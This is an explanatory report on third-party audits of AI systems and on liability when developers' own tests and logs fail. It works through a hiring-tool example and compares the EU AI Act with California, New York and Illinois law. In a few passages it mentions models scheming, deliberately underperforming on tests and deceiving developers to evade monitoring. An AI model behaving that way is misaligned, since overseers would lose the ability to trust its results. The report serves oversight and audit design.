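# Independent Audits of AI Systems and Liability When the Developer's Own Testing and Logging Fail

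## What developer-run testing and logging are, and what makes an audit independent

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the company that built it, against stated criteria and ends with a finding that the auditor signs. Similar audits have long existed for company accounts, food and aircraft, but AI audits are still new. Usually, the company that builds an AI system also tests it, decides how many errors to accept, and supplies the software that records what the system does after the sale.

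The developer, called the vendor where its interest in selling the system matters, builds the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it on its own applicants, customers or patients. The affected person receives the decision and usually has no contract with the developer. Sometimes there is also an auditor. These roles are the same whether the system is a narrow one that sorts job applications or a general-purpose model from one of the frontier developers, the few companies with the most capable models.

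In a keynote, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticized the usual arrangement, in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. How much harm this does depends on what the tests measure and what the records contain.

### One decision, from the test to the complaint

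Suppose a developer sells a tool that passes or rejects job applications. Before the sale, the developer tests it on 10,000 applicants from earlier hiring rounds, after experienced recruiters have marked which of them deserved an interview. The tool makes an error when it rejects an applicant the recruiters marked as deserving one. The developer has set a limit of 5% errors. The tool makes 400 errors, or 4%, and goes on sale.

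The developer chose everything about this test: the applicants, the recruiters, the meaning of "error", the limit, and the decision to report a single figure. That last choice does the damage. Of the 10,000 applicants, 9,000 have an unbroken work history, and the tool errs on 2% of them, or 180 people. The other 1,000 have a career gap, and the tool errs on 22% of them, or 220 people. A tenth of the applicants bear more than half of the errors, yet the average stays under the limit:

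0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 1.8% + 2.2% = 4%

If everyone else's error rate were 2%, the rate for people with gaps could rise to 32% before the total reached 5%. A smaller group would have no protection, because if only 100 of the 10,000 had gaps and the tool erred on every one of them, the total would still be only 2.98%.

An employer then buys the tool and becomes its deployer. The employer writes the job description, sets the score below which the tool rejects applicants, and decides whether a person reviews the rejections. Its mix of applicants also affects the tool's overall error rate. If 30% of them have career gaps, perhaps because the firm recruits parents returning to work, the tool errs on 8% of applicants, even though its error rates for applicants with and without gaps are unchanged. The overall rate exceeds 5% once more than 15% of applicants have gaps. The developer reported its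 result truthfully, but the employer cannot tell from that single figure that the result does not apply to its own applicants.

The tool then rejects an applicant whose CV shows fourteen months out of work. The log, meaning the stored record of what the system took in and did, contains her score but not the inputs or the version of the model that produced it, because the developer designed the log entry without them. When she complains six weeks later, the employer can confirm only that she scored below the cut-off. Even if someone found her CV in an old email, running it through the tool again might not reproduce the result. A language model may give different results for the same CV because somebody has updated the model or changed a setting, or simply by chance. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* treats this difficulty as central to AI testing. So neither the employer, the developer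 nor an auditor who arrives after the complaint can reconstruct the rejection. The applicant controlled no step and saw only the outcome. Whether anyone is legally liable to her is a separate question.

Part of the problem is that nobody was responsible for keeping the inputs. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, addresses this with a matrix that lists each party's responsibilities at each stage of a system's life, and interview questions to establish whether each party met them.

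Employers' suspicion of career gaps is well documented. Half of US companies had a filter that excluded applicants with more than six months out of work, according to an interview in Harvard Gazette's *New study says hidden workers are being excluded* (2021). Those filters were explicit rules in older software. When *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten current language models about career gaps, all ten leaned towards the opposite view, that candidates with gaps perform as well as others. But a model's stated opinion is a poor guide to its screening decisions. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) tested those decisions and found that many models could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate and did not reliably abstain when two candidates were equal. These findings don't support the example's figure of 22%, but they do suggest that an employer should want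 error rates from actual decisions for each group.

### When the tests and logs come with the product

Many businesses now buy AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks in other software with little human involvement. The vendor often sells tools for checking the agent in the same package. For example, OpenAI's Frontier, a platform for running agents inside a company, launched on 5 February 2026 with built-in evaluation tools, as Axios reported in *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026). OpenAI also advertises built-in monitoring and detailed logs, which it says make agents' actions visible and auditable. This is convenient for a buyer without engineers to spare, but it means the buyer relies on the seller's own tools to judge whether the agent works.

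Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)*, a set of instructions for customers, describes a much fuller record than the log in the hiring example. The trace of an agent's session includes its messages, calls to the language model, actions and metric scores. But the trace is kept in Salesforce's own data store, and the customer must have data collection switched on. The beta tool exports one session per request, and only if the session began in the previous 72 hours. An employer that first requested an export when a complaint arrived six weeks after the session would be too late, even if Salesforce still had the trace.

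People outside these companies know little about how such products perform. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation available at the end of 2025 for 30 prominent agents. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on third-party testing for 23, though companies may have done testing they did not publish. Its case study of an agent that businesses configure from a vendor's templates describes the finished product as joint work in which neither side can fully see the other's part, since the vendor cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model.

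### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use the terms "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties group, says this causes mismatched expectations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the three. An evaluation measures or characterises some property of a system or a company. Verification confirms whether one specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims by a qualified party, meant to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. How much assurance an audit gives depends on the access and effort behind it, and the paper defines four levels of assurance.

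In the hiring tool example, the 4% error rate came from an evaluation. A verifier who reran the test would confirm the developer's claim, since the tool does make fewer than 5% errors. The result of an audit would depend on its criteria. If they include error rates by group and records good enough for someone to repeat a decision, the tool fails both. If the only criterion is an overall error rate below 5%, even an honest and wholly independent auditor will approve a tool that errs on 22% of people with career gaps.

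Real audit rules have this limit too. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools. Bogen explains that the required figure is an "impact ratio": the selection or scoring rate for one demographic category divided by the rate for the most favoured category. A career gap is not a demographic category, so the 220 errors would show up only to the extent that gaps are more common in one category than another, for example among women. The California Legislature's *SB 813* ties the criteria to state law, and the audits it covers assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply.

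Measuring an AI system is no easier for an outside assessor than for its developer. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside review should reduce conflicts of interest and widen the range of expertise, but warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know.

### Who counts as independent

First-party review is a company checking its own product. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues (2022) define second-party review as a check by a customer or other contract partner, typically to confirm that the product meets the contract, and third-party review as a check by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the audit. Other papers use these terms differently, and their main disagreement is over the most common case, a firm that the developer hires. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls such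 a firm a second party because it has a contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it an "external" auditor and keeps "third party" for people whom the audited company did not hire. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) calls it a third party and uses "second party" even for another team inside the developer.

A reader therefore learns rather little from the label, and it is better to look at the particular ties between auditor and company. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software in which these ties differed considerably. HireVue retained the auditing firm ORCAA to examine its video-interview assessments. HireVue published the report, but readers had to accept a legal agreement to see it, and the report did not state how much influence the company had over the wording. Pymetrics let academic researchers audit its system, and the researchers published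 their contract, protocol and budget. The money went to their university as a research grant before they delivered any results, and pymetrics had no right to edit or withhold the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised that audit for apparent conflicts of interest.

Someone has to choose the auditor before any of these terms apply. A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. The choice can also be shared. Under Meta's 2022 settlement of a US government case over discriminatory housing advertisements, the company could propose a reviewer, but the government could object and ask a court to choose someone else.

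Nearly everyone agrees that an auditor's fee should not depend on the audit's result. Even then, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid relying on any one client for a large part of their income. Other professions typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

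An auditor's need for access can conflict with its independence. A journalist with no ties to the developer can send the hiring tool pairs of applications that are identical except for a fourteen-month gap, and show that the gap lowers the score. She cannot see the logs, the settings or the unreleased next version. An auditor with a contract may see all of these, but only while the developer allows it, and even full access cannot recover an input that was never logged. How much losing access would matter depends on the auditor's business. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, an assessor at Redwood, an AI safety research group, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten Redwood's existence. The loss would probably be much more serious for a firm whose income depends on working inside developers.

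An audit is useful mainly to the developer if the auditor has full access but cannot publish any findings. Freedom to publish includes control over how the findings are worded as well as whether they are released, and readers need to know which parts the company could change. A company may have legitimate reasons to keep some details confidential, such as trade secrets or security weaknesses, but the audit is not independent if the company can use confidentiality to remove a bad result.

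Even under a sound contract, an auditor may share the company's interests because they own its shares, sell it consulting services, worked there recently, or hope to work there soon. New York City's rule excludes anyone who helped develop or use the hiring tool, works for its vendor, or has a financial interest in the company under audit. Avoiding shared interests is harder in frontier AI because many of the people competent to audit a developer own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

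### Four views of what to do

One option is to leave testing and records with the developer, which knows its system best, and bring in outsiders mainly where they add expertise or capacity. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes this use of outsiders. A second option is to require audits by outside firms, because a developer under pressure to release a product is badly placed to judge whether it is safe enough. A third is for government to license or designate private verifiers. California took this route in September 2026, when its governor signed SB 813 and a companion bill that sets up a register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. The last is to rely on liability, letting companies choose their own checks and making them pay when a faulty decision gets past those checks and harms someone.

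## The case for leaving testing and records to the developer

Supporters of this view argue that the developer knows the system better than an outside assessor does. Its engineers chose the training data, watched the system's scores change during training, and remember which faults they have already fixed. An outside assessor usually gets access to the system late, with some documents and limited time to read them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, accepts that outsiders can find problems insiders miss, but says in its 2025 report that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes.

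Developers can also test sooner and act faster. A developer can test a half-trained model, find a fault and change the training the same week. An outsider first needs a contract, secure access and a copy of the model, which may be out of date by the time the results arrive. The developer of the hiring tool had all these advantages but never checked the tool's error rate by career gap, though it already had the data to do so in an afternoon and could have retrained the tool before selling it.

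Outside audits can also expose secrets. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for it and try to strip out its safeguards. Each outsider with access increases the risk of a leak. The Forum therefore wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and to show that they can protect it before they get any. Some of this is ordinary commercial caution, but a detailed account of how a safeguard works could also help someone get around it, and some tests require a version of the model with fewer safeguards than the public one. The Forum adds that few organisations can do this work, and that two assessors' results may be hard to compare without technical standards for the tests.

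### What the Forum wants outsiders to do

According to the Forum, a developer's own staff assess a frontier model in two stages. They first test whether it has a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. If it does, they judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to go ahead. Outsiders can help at either stage, and the Forum gives them three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

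Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, usually concentrating on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. Reruns can expose coding errors or show that a small change in wording alters the result. An assessor may instead examine a test's design, since a quiz about pathogens may measure knowledge of textbook microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. A third option is to review the developer's full reasoning from the test results to the decision to release. The Forum acknowledges that a design review cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs, and that a document review covers the safeguards the developer intended, which may differ from the ones in operation.

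Outsiders use their own methods to make testing more robust. The Forum's examples are METR, which measures how well models carry out AI research by themselves, and Apollo Research, which looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not give it. Hired attackers who try to break the safeguards also serve this purpose.

Supplementation is extra help with the developer's own testing, such as a biosecurity specialist designing a test that the developer then uses, or a contractor adding staff in a busy month. It can make the testing much better, but it gives nobody outside the company a reason to trust the result.

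The developer decides which of these functions it needs, when, and in what depth. For a model far from any danger threshold, the Forum thinks targeted confirmation may be enough. It also allows the developer's own employees to do open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the team that ran the original assessment. The report describes what member firms do or have considered doing, so it is good evidence of developers' views but weak evidence that the arrangement works.

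### Self-assessment in the EU AI Act

Even European law, which some people consider strict, already relies considerably on developers. The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including employment, education, essential services and policing, or products and safety components of products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. In a process called conformity assessment, the developer, which the Act calls the provider, must show that the system meets requirements on such matters as accuracy, bias and logging.

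For every use in Annex III except biometrics, European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes a procedure called internal control, with no outside body involved. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out what the provider does:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act.
2. It examines its technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements.
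3. It verifies that the design process, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match that documentation.

The hiring tool would take this route. Its developer would decide whether a 4% error rate was low enough and whether it had looked hard enough for bias, and no outsider would have to examine the tool before it went on sale. National market surveillance authorities can ask for the documentation afterwards.

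Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, may need assessment by a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. A provider that fully applies the EU's harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, may choose between internal control and a notified body. If neither exists, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body, which assesses the quality management system and the technical documentation. The provider can normally choose any notified body, but a public authority takes that role for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions.

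AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, which may require a notified body. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to choose outside assessment. If the product law lets manufacturers assess themselves when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also follow standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

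The EU's reason for relying on developers' own assessments differs from the Forum's. The European Commission's *Recital 125* cites the limited experience of existing product certifiers and the different nature of the risks, and concludes that outside assessment should stay narrow "at least in an initial phase". It does not argue that developers are the best judges of their systems. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring and the other Annex III uses, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Notified bodies are still far from having that capacity. The 2026 amendments added a list of codes for the types of system they may apply to assess, and biometric uses are the only Annex III uses with their own codes.

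These duties have not started yet. The EU postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the standards were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities. For AI in products under Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. Annex III systems that are on the market before their deadline will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. The exemption covers a system's type and model rather than individual copies, so a developer that first sells its hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to new private employers for years without any conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

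The delay also affects biometrics. If there are still no standards or substitute specifications in December 2027, every new high-risk biometric system will need to be assessed by a notified body. Once the standards arrive, developers that follow them can go back to assessing their own systems.

### Publication and reporting in California and New York

California and New York's laws for frontier developers require them to describe their safety practices and report serious incidents, but don't require an audit. Illinois has adopted an audit requirement.

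The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, which safeguards they apply and how they protect unreleased model weights. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

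A developer's framework must cover the use of third parties to assess risks, and its report on each model must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by writing that it used none. The developer also writes the framework it is held to. Breaking that framework is a violation, but the developer can change it by publishing the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

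New York's RAISE Act began as something stronger. Earlier drafts included third-party audits, which the final version omits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's closely, with a few differences:

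| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds to believe it happened |
| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek the fine | Attorney General | Attorney General |
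| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No |

Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as the model helping with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A lost job interview falls far short of this definition, so these laws do nothing for the applicant with the fourteen-month gap.

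### "Grading their own homework"

Critics object that a developer testing its own system profits if the system passes, while the harm from a wrong result falls on other people. Defenders answer that a developer has strong reasons to be honest: the law punishes false statements, employees can report misconduct, and a company caught hiding a danger would lose its customers' trust.

This answer has some merit, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who are the most likely to know the truth. They may report to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must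 also give them an anonymous way to report internally. If an employee sues and shows that unlawful retaliation contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

But these measures all target dishonesty, and the developer of the hiring tool didn't lie, since its tool did have a 4% error rate. Both state laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer that reports the result of a poor test and sincerely believes it will often be exempt. Whistleblowers can reveal results that managers buried, but they can't help when the company never ran the test.

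Even against deliberate concealment, the answer depends on how likely the developer is to be caught. Suppose that hiding a bad result lets a company release a model a month early, which is worth $20 million to it, and that discovery would cost it a $1 million fine and $200 million in lost business. A company that cared only about money would hide the result unless it put the chance of discovery above about 10%:

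20 / (1 + 200) ≈ 0.0995

These figures are invented, and a real company might face several fines at once or employ people who refuse to lie. In this example, though, nearly all the deterrence comes from the risk to the company's reputation, and the fine adds little. Without the fine, the threshold would be exactly 10%, and with New York's original $10 million fine, it would be about 9.5%. If the lost business came to only $15 million, hiding the result would pay even if discovery were certain.

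California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the developer writes, and SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or inspect the records behind those summaries. The time limit for reporting an incident starts when the developer discovers it. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer can report such deception only if it notices it, and skilful deception is less likely to be noticed.

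Customers and the press are no better placed, because they cannot punish a company for results they never see, and most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed had no published internal safety results. Harm sometimes exposes a bad system, but for the risks these laws address, that could mean waiting until dozens of people are dead. The hiring tool's harm is spread across many applicants, each of whom sees only their own rejection and cannot tell that the tool errs eleven times as often on people with career gaps.

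The Forum's own report describes assessors who do confirmation work. Such an assessor, given access to the 10,000 test results and a mandate to question the test's design, would have had a good chance of finding the 22%. Under this view, though, the developer decides whether to invite one.

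## The case for mandatory audits by outside firms

A legal mandate requires every company above a certain size to hire an outside auditor on a schedule, even if it would rather not. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest argument for auditing frontier developers, but to spread the practice they recommend relying more on insurance and government purchasing than on a legal duty. One of their premises does point towards a mandate. Audits always cost something, so if only some companies have them, the careful companies pay while the public remains at risk from the careless ones.

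These authors have a stake in the outcome. The lead author co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that wants to make such audits "effective and universal", as Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI*. Several co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would probably get some of the auditing work. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the estimates of cost and timing come from people who want audits to happen.

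### Why publication is not enough

The California and New York laws make developers publish more about safety. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders cannot tell from published information alone how far to trust a developer, because many of the important facts are confidential, often for good reason, and take expertise to interpret. For example, a developer might announce that its filter stops 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. To judge that figure, a reader would need to see the test requests and know how the filter recognises them, but publishing this information would help people get past the filter. An auditor can examine it in private and publish only a conclusion.

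Even people who favour openness accept some secrecy in evaluations. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute has argued for maximum transparency by evaluators, except on details of weapons hazards, cyber datasets and ways of defeating safeguards, which it says they should withhold.

Brundage and colleagues expect confidential information to become more important to audits. Developers may use some dangerous systems only inside the company, and may publish less about their safeguards as criminals and governments misuse AI. A system made of several interacting models reveals less through its final answers, and a capable model may deliberately do badly on a test. An auditor who can test only the public product would miss much of this.

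They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a true finding about one system can mislead people about the rest, much as the hiring tool's 4% error rate was accurate but measured too little. A developer's best-known chatbot may be well protected while a version built for one customer has weaker safeguards. The chatbot's behaviour can change when someone adds a tool or loosens a filter, even if the underlying model stays the same. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may help with it when it runs inside an agent that splits the task into steps. Protecting the public product also does little good if a thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded research server.

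There is some evidence that outsiders with access find real problems. UK AISI and its US counterpart have tested models before release and identified safety issues that the developers then fixed. But these were government institutes working with developers that had agreed to take part, so their results are weak evidence of how a commercial firm would do with an unwilling client. Brundage and colleagues still prefer private auditors, because they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight and because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. They would have governments set minimum rules for auditors and punish negligent ones.

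### Four levels of assurance

An audit could be three weeks of testing or several years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know which. The costs and dates below are their January 2026 estimates, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Access to AI systems | Cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
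| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to internals, plus samples of training and testing logs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
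| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own private tests on one system, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews a few key staff. It accepts most of what the company tells it without checking. An audit at this level can find dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests, or obvious discrepancies between a policy and the company's documents. It can miss capabilities that appear only with skilled prompting, and it cannot detect a model the company never mentioned. The authors count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They acknowledge that some other professions would not call such a short engagement an audit.

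An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It reruns a sample of the company's tests, checks that the model it examined is the one customers use, and looks for signs that the model underperformed on purpose. It also reads the records of release decisions and asks staff in several departments how those decisions were really made. This way, an auditor can catch a company that was negligent or reported only its best results. It still assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving it. For the hiring tool, an AAL-1 auditor might well have repeated the test and got 4% again. An AAL-2 auditor with the individual test results could have found the 22% if someone had thought to sort the applicants by career gap.

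An AAL-3 audit covers the whole company. The lead auditor stays for years, may examine any system or decision, and follows major training runs and releases as they happen. Records of computing use help the auditor spot large undisclosed training runs. Someone other than the company must pay the auditor, and an oversight body receives the auditor's unredacted reports. Such an audit should catch most concealment, though it could still fail if someone had compromised the monitoring tools or if several parties colluded.

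AAL-4 is for a company or country that may be trying hard to cheat. The authors borrow from arms control and intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Several independent teams would inspect sites without notice, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The authors considered this infeasible in January 2026.

For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. That group might include, for example, any company that within the past year had produced a system no more than three months behind the best then available. Both levels are much better at catching mistakes than lies. They would help with a developer that never looked at career gaps, but much less with one that hides a bad result to release a month early.

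The proposed ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit raises practical problems. It covers direct holdings, but many people own a little of a frontier developer through an index fund, and the proposal would have lead auditors disclose such indirect conflicts. Former employees of a private company may be unable to sell their shares quickly. If a long wait between working for a developer and auditing it would exclude too many experts, the proposal would let recent employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors. A lead auditor could then become a front for a conflicted subcontractor who does all the real work, which is one reason the proposal calls for the lead auditor to sign the findings.

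### What Illinois requires

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), after the bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), also proposed a yearly audit of each developer's compliance with its own safety protocol. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, the new law's sponsor, said it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats). Apart from the audit, the law is very similar to those of California and New York, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

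The Illinois bill now called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of large frontier developers. It uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and it includes later fine-tuning in the computing total and affiliates' revenue in the revenue total. A smaller company with an equally dangerous model needs no auditor, and neither does an ordinary seller of hiring software.

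The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing statements about their ownership and paying a share of the scheme's running costs. The duties to have a safety framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that qualifies after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

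The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The payment cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest" or specify whether an employee's shares count. The report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, so someone with a conflict may be able to take part if the report discloses it. The act sets no waiting period for former employees of the developer, doesn't limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client, and doesn't expressly ban the firm from selling that client consulting services.

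The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking, copying and removal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on the terms for evaluators working inside developers, accepts that such security rules have a place but warns that too much control over an evaluator's notes and records could undermine the evaluator's independence. An auditor who could not keep notes may also be unable to show how it reached a disputed finding. The act mentions only "materials", not tests on a model, so a developer could argue that documents are enough. The audit would then involve less technical testing than AAL-1.

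The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also explain the audit's methods and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out their safety duties.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The rules for redaction are much the same as in California. The developer must also keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

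The text of the act gives the state no right to the full audit report, though lawyers have disagreed about this. The developer must send the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General "a copy of the redacted report", and when either asks for access, the developer provides the report "with redactions". The disagreement may come from a separate provision that exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests. That provision would protect a full copy if, for instance, a developer volunteered one, but it doesn't require anyone to hand one over. The next year's auditor could provide some check on the redactions, since it can see the unredacted text and audits compliance with the redaction rules.

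The maximum penalties match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and again only the Attorney General can seek them. Violations include failing to have the audit done and failing to follow one's own framework. The act contains no penalty for a careless auditor. Brundage and colleagues' estimates put the price of an AAL-2 audit at about the maximum fine for skipping the first audit, so the fine alone is a weak reason to buy a thorough one. Still, the price should not be a great burden, since $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

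A developer may eventually be able to comply by following a federal law instead, if the Illinois agency designates one that requires equivalent incident reporting and independent audits.

### Following a framework that may be inadequate

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from transparency to verification. That is accurate in a narrow sense, since the auditor mainly checks whether the developer followed its own plan, not whether the plan was good enough. The act requires a framework to address subjects such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that follow from them, but the developer sets the thresholds.

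A developer's framework might require extra safeguards if a model scores above 80% on a 200-question quiz about pathogens. Suppose a new model gets 148 questions right, or 74%, and the developer releases it without those safeguards. The auditor confirms that the developer gave the quiz, marked it correctly and followed its own rule, and signs a report of full compliance. Yet the quiz may measure only textbook knowledge, a weakness that the Frontier Model Forum itself warns about, and the model may still be able to help someone make a weapon. The auditor could point this out, but the act doesn't require it to, as the recommendations it must make are about "ensuring compliance".

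The act comes closest to addressing the framework's adequacy when it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit covers that ban too. If the developer announced that the quiz proved its model harmless, an auditor might call that misleading, though the developer could rely on the same good-faith exemption as in California and New York.

A compliance audit may encourage developers to promise less, because a vague commitment is easier to keep than a precise one. Where developers can rewrite their frameworks, as they can in California, a developer that fails an audit because of a demanding promise could drop the promise before the next audit.

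Still, without an audit, outsiders may not know whether the company gave the quiz. And because the framework is public, biosecurity experts can criticise the quiz whatever the auditor concludes. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would go further, judging a developer against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. The auditors would choose their own measures and could widen the inquiry if they found something worrying.

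### The standards an auditor could use

Under the Illinois act, auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The term "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, where it refers to an established body of rules. Frontier AI has no equivalent yet. Several partial standards exist, but Brundage and colleagues find no set of audit criteria that is both widely accepted and detailed enough to use.

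AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets requirements for the conditions in which an evaluator works. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. The evaluator needs at least the ability to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally access to its internals. It needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must also control the scope and methods of the evaluation and how the results are presented. Brundage and colleagues add that under AEF-1 the evaluator's pay cannot depend on its findings, and that it must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

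A developer and an auditor could write these terms into an Illinois contract and remove much of the doubt about access. But AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, and an evaluator that has good conditions this year may lose them next year. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but didn't control the computing power, data, funding and model access the tests required, were at most partially independent. The sample is small and the projects were very different from audits of frontier developers, but an auditor that runs its tests on a developer's computers would be in a similar position unless the law guaranteed its access.

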